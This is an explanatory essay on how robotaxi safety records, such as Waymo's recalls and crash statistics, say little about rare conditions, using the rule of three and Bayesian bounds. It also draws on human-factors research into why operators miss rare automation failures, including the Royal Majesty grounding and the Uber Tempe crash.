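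A city whose buses have no cameras may record few violations even if its robotaxis behave just as badly. Similarly, Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't directly show how often the cars passed a bus, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it.

Passengers, other drivers and police saw some of the freeway failures. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a CBS News report on the June recall, includes a video about a Bay Area couple who said their car sped through a construction zone followed by police. In November another driver filmed the car that tried to pass the highway patrol, and Rivers reported that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Waymo's safety committee met about the Phoenix entries on 20 April, nine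 days after the first and one day after the group of five. It reacted to the seven Bay Area entries the next day.

Few passengers will ever see such a failure. The company counted 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If all 4,488 cars were in service throughout, that is about one incident for every 16,000 days a car was in service. A person who watched the same car every day would wait about 45 years on average to see one, or less if that car spent more time than others on freeways, while the whole fleet's records would show one every three or four days.

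### The fleet's crash record

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that the company published in September 2026 and Rivers repeated in reporting the November recalls. The company compares its fleet with what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. In general, such a comparison calculates

reduction = 1 − (fleet's crashes per mile) / (human drivers' crashes per mile on comparable roads).

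If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the distance the fleet covered, a 95% reduction means the fleet had five. With so few crashes, luck noticeably affects the result. A fleet with a long-run average of anywhere from about 2 to 12 crashes over that distance could plausibly have had five, so the real reduction could be between about 88% and 98%. Even an 88% reduction would be a large improvement.

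The choice of benchmark could matter more than luck. Waymo decides where and when its cars drive, and after the flood it withdrew them from some roads in bad weather. If the human figure includes driving in storms while the robotaxis stay parked, the robotaxis will look safer by comparison. Road type matters too, because crash rates differ between freeways and city streets. A fair benchmark has to change whenever the operational design domain does. The 95% figure also comes from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the result.

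More importantly, a crash rate leaves out most of the failures in this section. Waymo says that neither the school bus defect it recalled in 2025 nor the autumn closed-lane incidents caused a collision, so they would not add to the fleet's crash total however often they happened. Waymo's cars do sometimes crash, and in January 2026 one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. But the company could be right about serious crashes even if its cars kept making a dangerous mistake in one uncommon situation, as long as nobody had yet been hit.

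Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, so it would help to compare them with robotaxis on this mistake. Austin's school district reported thousands of violations during the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. In the January incident with the remote agent, six vehicles passed the same bus, and the NTSB noted that a passenger car followed the Waymo past it. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the 2025 recall.

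These totals can't show which kind of driver is safer around buses, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped bus. Without that number, the 20 citations in Austin are hard to interpret, because they would be 1% of 2,000 encounters but 0.01% of 200,000.

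## How much does a good record reveal about rare conditions?

### The rule of three

A fleet that has met 200 stopped school buses without a violation has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate may well be higher. A fleet that fails once in 500 encounters would have about a two-in-three chance of completing 200 without a failure. Statisticians therefore work out how high the true rate could be before a clean record would become unlikely.

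Suppose each of n trials fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean encounters, the bound is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one fleet in 20 would have a clean record. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1.5%, because that chance would also depend on what engineers knew about the cars beforehand.

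*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to deaths on US roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

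Waymo's fleet has since reached that distance. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they cover millions more each week. But the 275 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, although a larger improvement would take fewer miles to show. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it operates.

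Assessing more common outcomes takes much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement for reported injuries at 3.9 million miles without one, and Waymo already reports a statistically significant 82% reduction in injury crashes. Newer fleets have less evidence about deaths. According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed that distance, possibly including some miles with a human supervisor. Even without a death, 10 million miles would show only that the rate is no higher than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times the human rate.

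Some industries set targets that no record could confirm in time. Lohn lists a target of roughly one failure in a billion hours for the most critical aircraft software. Confirming that target under the rule of three would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years of continuous flying by 10,000 aircraft.

### How few miles are flooded

The rule of three applies separately to each condition, and rare conditions have few trials. Suppose flooded roads make up 1 mile in 100,000. A fleet that drives 100 million miles then covers about 1,000 flooded miles. If it never fails, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 3 per 100 million miles, but the upper bound for flooded roads is 3 per 1,000 flooded miles.

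The weaker bound for floods matters when conditions change. If a wet season raised the share of miles driven on flooded roads to 1%, the overall failure rate could reach a thousand times the original bound. The fleet would need to drive 300,000 flooded miles without a failure to lower the bound for floods to 1 failure per 100,000 flooded miles. At the original share of flooded roads, that would take 30 billion miles of driving in all.

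A fleet that avoids floods, as Waymo's did after San Antonio, gathers even less evidence of how it handles them. If a fleet has never met a condition, its record sets no upper limit on how often it would fail there. Waymo says the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so its safety record contains almost no direct evidence of how its cars would handle snow.

### Storms, new software and new cities

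The bound of 3 per 1,000 also assumes that each flooded mile is an independent trial. But one storm can flood many miles, and every car in the fleet may run the same model. Suppose the 1,000 flooded miles came from ten storms and, within each storm, the cars either all coped or all failed, so that the fleet has only ten independent trials. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 then gives a bound of 26%, so the cars could fail in a quarter of all storms and still have about a 1-in-20 chance of a clean record. Real storms vary from street to street, so the effective number of trials lies somewhere between 10 and 1,000, but we can't tell where from the mileage alone.

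The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini made this point about the RAND analysis in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025).

Waymo combines the miles driven under all its software releases, arguing that separating them would reduce statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. This is reasonable for the stated purpose of measuring the service's effect so far, but the combined record is weaker evidence about the current release. If that release had driven 10 million miles without a certain kind of failure, its own record would bound the rate at 3 per 10 million miles, however well earlier releases had done. Earlier miles are still some evidence when most of the software is unchanged. But Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school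 buses after a single update in August 2025, and miles driven before that update could not have revealed the problem. Waymo says it assesses each new release separately before using it.

The same applies to new places. By October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The 271.3 million miles came from only five metropolitan areas, with about a third driven in Phoenix. Much of that experience should carry over, because ordinary traffic is similar in most American cities. Engineers can learn least from it about conditions that are common in the new city and rare in the old ones.

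### What an average hides

Waymo publishes results by city and by type of crash, so readers can see some of the places where the evidence is thin. In the Atlanta area, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries, reported as a 100% reduction. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and average human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, a clean record is much stronger evidence.

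The overall 82% reduction in injury crashes also combines very different results. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 404, a reduction of 96%. In front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver hits the Waymo from behind, they had 88 compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of 48%. Comparisons by weather or time of day are harder because the figures Waymo uses for human mileage are annual averages.

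Average scores can also hide inconsistency in AI models that answer questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also used the six answers to estimate how often each model would get all four variants in a family right four times each. The five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best reached 92%.

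If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Repeating a question that a model can already answer therefore adds little evidence about other questions.

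Even close variants could produce different results. When one of the 12 leading models made any error in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same variant. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models failed in 78 of 108 tries on that variant and in 11 of 324 tries on the other three combined.

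Scores also varied by subject. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the top five, was consistently right on 97.5% of families in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 70% in vision.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so 86% isn't an estimate of success in everyday use. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly. But the result shows that models with a small difference in average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

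### Testing rare conditions directly

Engineers can search for hard cases instead of waiting for them. In the flood example, 1,000 miles on a flooded test track would provide as many trials as 100 million ordinary miles. The comparison assumes that the staged floods resemble real ones in depth, lighting and traffic, and that the testers thought to test floods. A failure found this way proves that the system can fail, but finding no failures is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

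Simulation lets engineers repeat such tests in many more floods than a fleet would encounter. They can then weight each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs. If a car completed 10,000 simulated flooded miles without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate in floods would be 3 per 10,000 miles. If 1 mile in 100,000 were flooded, floods would add at most 3 failures per billion miles to the overall rate. But both the share of flooded miles and the simulated failure rate have to be right. The share may change with the season or the city, and the simulator must reproduce what the sensors would receive and how other drivers would react.

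Waymo used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because the road record is still too short to provide it. But the reconstructions begin with human mistakes, so they would not include a car that stops for a school bus and then drives on because its software calculates that the car is in the way. Simulation can test only conditions that someone can model, so a hazard that nobody anticipated may be missing from both the training data and the simulated tests.

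Near misses happen more often than crashes, so a company can measure their rate sooner. To predict crashes from them, it has to assume a stable ratio between the two, and such ratios can differ between drivers. Waymo's figures imply about 18 injury crashes for every serious one among human drivers and about 60 for its own cars, although the estimate for its cars is based on only about three serious crashes. The company also has to recognise the near misses, and a car that mistakes shallow floodwater for wet asphalt and gets through may not record one.

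Bayesian methods combine the road record with earlier evidence, such as design reviews and track tests. In a conservative version, engineers state only their confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value, ε. The calculation then makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with that statement. After n independent trials without a failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit, b, is at least

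θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose ε is 1 failure in 100,000 miles and b is 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 flooded miles without a failure, engineers who were 90% confident beforehand that the rate was no higher than ε can be at least 96% confident that it is below b. If they were only 50% confident, the figure is 73%. The rule of three would require about 3,000 failure-free flooded miles to set its 95% bound at b. The method can save a lot of driving, but only if the earlier evidence justifies the starting confidence. Track tests in shallow water may not justify 90% confidence about deep water.

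Reporting results by condition requires no new driving, and it shows where the evidence is thin. A company could publish how many flooded roads, stopped school buses and closed lanes its cars had encountered, along with the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate for each. This assumes that the cars or their engineers label the conditions correctly. Each category will also have a wider margin of error than the whole record. Even a large record may include few miles with a particular combination of conditions. If rain, darkness and roadworks each affected 1 mile in 100 independently, all three would coincide on 1 mile in a million, or about 271 miles of Waymo's total.

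## Why do people miss the failures of a system that usually works?

A reliable fleet fails rarely, so its records contain few failures and the person watching it sees few. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined this problem in industrial process plants, where computers handled normal running and a human operator had to step in when something went wrong. Companies install automatic controls because the controls do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the controls are working, a task Bainbridge thought nobody could do well.

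Operators miss failures partly because they must watch for something that almost never happens. A computer may also decide faster than a person can, using more information, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, someone in the driver's seat of a robotaxi can see that the car is slowing down for water, but cannot see the car's estimate of how deep the water is.

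Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a car's steering slowly goes out of alignment and the software corrects for the error. The car stays in its lane, and the person watching sees nothing wrong until the error grows too large for the software to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

People who control a system by hand watch its behaviour as part of the job. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when controlling a system manually than when monitoring an automated one. Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She recommended alarms for rare events, but someone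 must then notice when an alarm stops working.

### Attention fades during a long watch

Bainbridge drew on the work of Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied why radar operators in the Second World War missed signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, about 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

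Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That claim goes further than Mackworth's figures support, since his volunteers were still catching more than 70% of the signals after two hours. But they had a signal to find every two or three minutes, while someone watching a single robotaxi might wait decades to see it enter a closed freeway lane.

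The vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been watching, so it also affects people who monitor unreliable systems. It can't by itself explain why a longer record of success would make the next failure harder to catch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), a review of research on automated cockpits and similar systems, treats the decrement and overreliance on a reliable system as separate reasons for missed failures.

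### People miss more of what they seldom see

People also miss things more often simply because they are rare, an effect psychologists have measured with visual search tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a target object among other objects in a series of pictures. When half the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

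Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Suppose each case gives the observer an amount of evidence, x, that something is wrong. In normal cases x follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In problem cases the curve has the same shape but is centred on d′, which measures the observer's sensitivity. The observer reports a problem whenever x is above a threshold, t. If p is the share of cases with a problem, the threshold that keeps the expected cost of errors lowest is

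t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

If half the cases have a problem, an observer with a d′ of 3 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad does best with a threshold of 1.5 and misses about 7% of problems. If only 1% of cases have a problem, the best threshold rises to about 3.0 and the observer misses 51%. Over 10,000 cases at that 1% rate, raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3.0 adds about 45 missed problems but prevents about 650 false alarms. Minimizing total errors therefore means missing a larger share of problems when they are rare, even if eyesight and attention are unchanged.

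If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% is 1.5 again. Stopping a robotaxi needlessly is usually a nuisance, while failing to stop it may kill someone. An operator therefore has good reason to keep a low threshold, but the experiments suggest that people raise it anyway.

*Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed five online experiments with licensed drivers. The drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that called for an immediate response. When they got feedback after each clip, they missed at least twice as large a share of hazards when 4% of clips showed one as when 50% did, even among the most dangerous quarter of hazards. The effect was smaller without feedback. In one experiment, telling half the participants about the effect beforehand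 didn't reduce it. Real driving gives people more than a third of a second of context, so the exact ratio may not carry over to the road.

The shift in threshold is well established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

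Across these studies, the shift was larger when people got feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues suggest that each confirmation that nothing was there strengthens the expectation of finding nothing next time. They also warn that such experiments may exaggerate the effect for jobs where people don't immediately learn whether they were right. Operators get only partial feedback. Every uneventful trip seems to confirm that the car made no mistakes, but a trip with a silent failure looks uneventful too.

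Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the same effect in airport security staff.

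People may be more likely to miss a target when that particular kind of target is rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a computer game about screening luggage in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted only 27% of those items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If the same holds for robotaxis, an operator may reliably catch the mistakes a car makes every week and still miss one it makes once a year. Failures caused by unfamiliar conditions are likely to be among the rare ones.

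Wandering attention may account for part of the rarity effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among L shapes, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After one in four displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Participants were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical models, the target's rarity added little to predictions of accuracy once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. They still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect, because the models fitted almost equally well and two decades of earlier work suggests that it does.

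Mind wandering increased both misses and false alarms in this experiment, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a higher threshold. That is hard to reconcile with the 62 comparisons, where sensitivity did not decline. Feedback may partly explain the difference, because Dewis and colleagues withheld it and it seems to cause much of the shift in threshold. A bored operator who gets no feedback may miss things mainly because of mind wandering, while one who constantly sees that all is well may miss them mainly because of a higher threshold.

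### Attention moves to other work

In most real jobs, operators have other work to do while they monitor an automated system. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They performed a tracking task by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed.

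For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, its detection rate switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those with variable automation. The difference became clear after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all malfunctions, however reliable the automation was.

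The participants were evidently able to detect the failures. They had three tasks to attend to, and those with constant automation seem to have given more attention to the other two. This pattern is called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its real risk of failure warrants.

In the experiment, whether the automation's reliability stayed constant had a significant effect on how well people monitored it, but the level of reliability did not. People whose automation missed almost half of all malfunctions did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation missed one in eight. Bagheri and Jamieson used the same design in 2004 and did find an effect of level, with poorer monitoring when reliability was constantly high. A driverless car's reliability in familiar conditions is both constant and high, but the evidence that constancy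 affects monitoring is stronger than the evidence that a higher level does.

Even automation that catches 88% of malfunctions fails far more often than a robotaxi. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. About half of the participants who were also doing other tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session. Long monitoring and other tasks can therefore both contribute to the same missed failure.

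An earlier study, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), found no such problem. Volunteers watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, some of them with a computer aid that pointed out potential conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice, and the people using it noticed the conflicts about as well as those without it. The volunteers had nothing else to do, and people in the 1993 experiment also did well when monitoring was their only task, so the two results are consistent.

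In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices. A safety driver who only watches the road should be less prone to complacency than a remote employee who also answers passengers' calls, although the safety driver is more likely to get bored.

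Researchers are less certain why people shift their attention away. Excessive trust may be one reason. In one study, people who came to trust the automation more were slower to resume manual control after it failed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) did not replicate that result. It found no effect of trust, though people who were more engaged in the task did respond faster under the more extensive automation. Another possibility is that reliable automation lets the mind wander. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) tested this with 16 people and found, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, that the amount of mind wandering didn't depend on the automation's reliability. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

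### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB found that the cable to its GPS antenna came loose within about an hour of departure. Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed and doesn't correct for wind or current. The receiver gave a brief alarm and showed the letters "DR" in small type. It kept sending positions to the autopilot, which did not detect the switch.

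The autopilot followed the planned route according to the positions it received, but wind and current slowly pushed the ship off course. About 34 hours after leaving port, the *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost income.

The officers still plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver the autopilot used, so their plots agreed with the autopilot. They did not compare it with the ship's independent radio navigation system, which would have shown the error. As the ship approached the coast, one officer saw a radar echo roughly where he expected a buoy and assumed that was the source. The echo came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck. Another officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had.

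Several of the effects measured in the laboratory may have contributed. A complete loss of GPS was rare, the receiver had been dependable, and the officers had other duties on the bridge. The radar echo was ambiguous, and people interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they expect. We can't tell from one accident how much each effect contributed, or how often other crews in the same position noticed the "DR" and reconnected the cable.

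The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the system's design. The same officers might have avoided the accident if the alarm had been louder and had kept sounding until someone acknowledged it.

### Is "complacency" a good explanation?

Critics object that investigators often use the word "complacency" without explaining anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) called it a folk model, a familiar label that sounds like a psychological mechanism but doesn't describe one. If an investigator concludes that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers missed the failure because they were complacent, the only evidence of complacency may be that they missed the failure.

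Some critics propose a stricter test of complacency, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site. An observer would have to show that someone looked at an instrument less often than was optimal, given what the system was doing at the time. But the optimal rate is very hard to determine rigorously. Hourly plots might have been frequent enough if the officers had used a second source, so their failing may have been in where they looked.

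The word "complacency" can also shift blame onto the operator. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's 2000 comment that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". It also describes Innes-Jones's proposal to talk instead about how people perceive and tolerate risk. That description fits a near miss in 2015 near Doncaster, England, where railway workers walked back from a site while trains were still running on the line. They had done the same earlier without incident and assumed it would be fine again after lunch.

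These criticisms apply less to the experiments than to accident reports. Parasuraman and colleagues compared groups under controlled conditions, so their finding that people caught 33% of failures in one condition and 82% in another doesn't depend on what anyone calls the effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of simple networks of connected units that reproduced both the basic effect and the influence of varying reliability. The model shows one way the pattern could arise, though people's brains may work differently.

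Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broaden their earlier criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that engineers wrongly treat people's variability as a weakness, when systems work only because people adapt to situations that designers failed to imagine. Experiments that count missed failures can't measure this contribution, even though an operator who misses half of a car's rare mistakes still catches the other half.

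Moray and Inagaki also pointed out that checking a reliable system less often can be rational. A simple model shows why. Suppose an operator looks at a system every T minutes, and each look costs an amount c in neglected work. Failures begin at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each costs k per minute until the operator next looks. A failure lasts T/2 minutes on average before the operator notices it, so the total cost per minute is

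c/T + λkT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λk)).

If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. An operator who follows this rule takes ten times as long, on average, to notice a failure. But failures are 100 times rarer, so the total harm from late detection falls to a tenth of what it was.

The calculation depends on the operator knowing the current failure rate. Suppose a storm makes the system as unreliable as it was before the improvement, and the operator keeps checking it at the longer interval. Late detection then does ten times as much harm as it did with the old system and the old interval. The operator's habits, like the learned model's parameters, fit the average conditions of the past.

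Other models lead to different conclusions. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modeled the flight simulation task and found that the best rate of checking did not depend on the automation's reliability. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The optimal rate evidently depends on which losses a model includes, so it is difficult to prove that an operator checked too little.

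### When is a system with harder-to-catch failures less safe?

The share of failures that an operator catches is only half of what determines safety. The other half is how often the system fails:

uncaught failures per use = failure rate × (1 − share caught).

In a hypothetical example, System A fails fairly often and its operator stays alert, while System B rarely fails and its operator pays much less attention. A change in conditions then makes both systems fail once in every ten uses. If each operator keeps catching the same share of failures as before, System B's operator will miss a larger share.

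| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in routine use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share the operator catches | 80% | 20% |
| Uncaught failures in routine use | 1 in 500 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Failures after the shift | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Uncaught failures after the shift | 2 in 100 | 8 in 100 |

In routine use, B's failures are much harder to catch than A's, but B is still 25 times safer because it rarely fails. After the shift, B is four times more dangerous than A. Its earlier advantage came from the system's reliability rather than from the operator, and the shift has removed that reliability.

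Which system is safer overall depends on how common the shifted conditions are. If they make up 1% of use, A has about 218 uncaught failures in 100,000 uses and B has about 88. B is safer in that case, although 80 of its 88 uncaught failures happen in that 1%. A becomes safer once shifted conditions exceed about 3.1% of use. A company expanding from a dry city to one that often floods could pass that level without changing its software or staff.

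The example assumes that B loses its whole advantage when conditions change, but a better system may well keep some of it. If B failed in fewer than 1 in 40 uses after the shift, it would have fewer uncaught failures than A, even with its inattentive operator. Some failures are also much worse than others, so a count of uncaught failures doesn't fully measure harm.

The 20% figure is also a guess. None of these experiments measured how many failures people catch when a system fails once in 10,000 uses, because observing even 100 failures would take about a million uses. The nearest equivalent is Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, in which the system failed once and about half of the participants caught it. If B's operator caught half of its failures, about 5 in every 100 uses after the shift would end in an uncaught failure, and shifted conditions would have to make up about 6% of use before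 A became safer.

Operators may also adapt. If B's operator notices the first few failures and starts catching 80% of the rest, B soon becomes as safe as A in the new conditions. The 1993 experiment gives some reason for hope, since people whose automation kept changing caught most of its failures. But the operator has to notice that something has changed, and if the failures are silent, the operator may not notice until after they cause harm.

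## Can operators be kept alert and ready to take over?

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the final seconds, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

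| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
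| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

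Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. The software paused before any hard braking and did not alert the operator during the pause. Uber had also capped automatic braking below what the car could physically do, and the software would not brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't prevent. The company relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

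The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. When she looked up, about one second before impact, the car was roughly 18 metres from the woman. It needed about 20 metres to stop under full braking, so even an instant reaction would have been too late to stop. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

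The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her time to learn to trust the car. But she started streaming before the car reached a public road that night, and a single case isn't enough to distinguish complacency from ordinary rule-breaking.

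The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight. Uber had foreseen the hazard, since its training used dummies to represent jaywalking pedestrians, and it relied on operators to cover this known weakness. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked any of the operator involved in the crash.

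### Why noticing is not enough

An operator who looks up in time must still understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system* (de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) reports a driving simulator experiment in which automation kept each of 20 participants' cars in a closely spaced line of traffic. When the automation failed, drivers had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 10 centimetres from the car in front, but only half took over. With 20 participants, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

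Drivers can also fail while looking straight at the hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers supervising a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act.

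Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded, and that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. A test track may encourage that trust, because people assume researchers won't let them get hurt.

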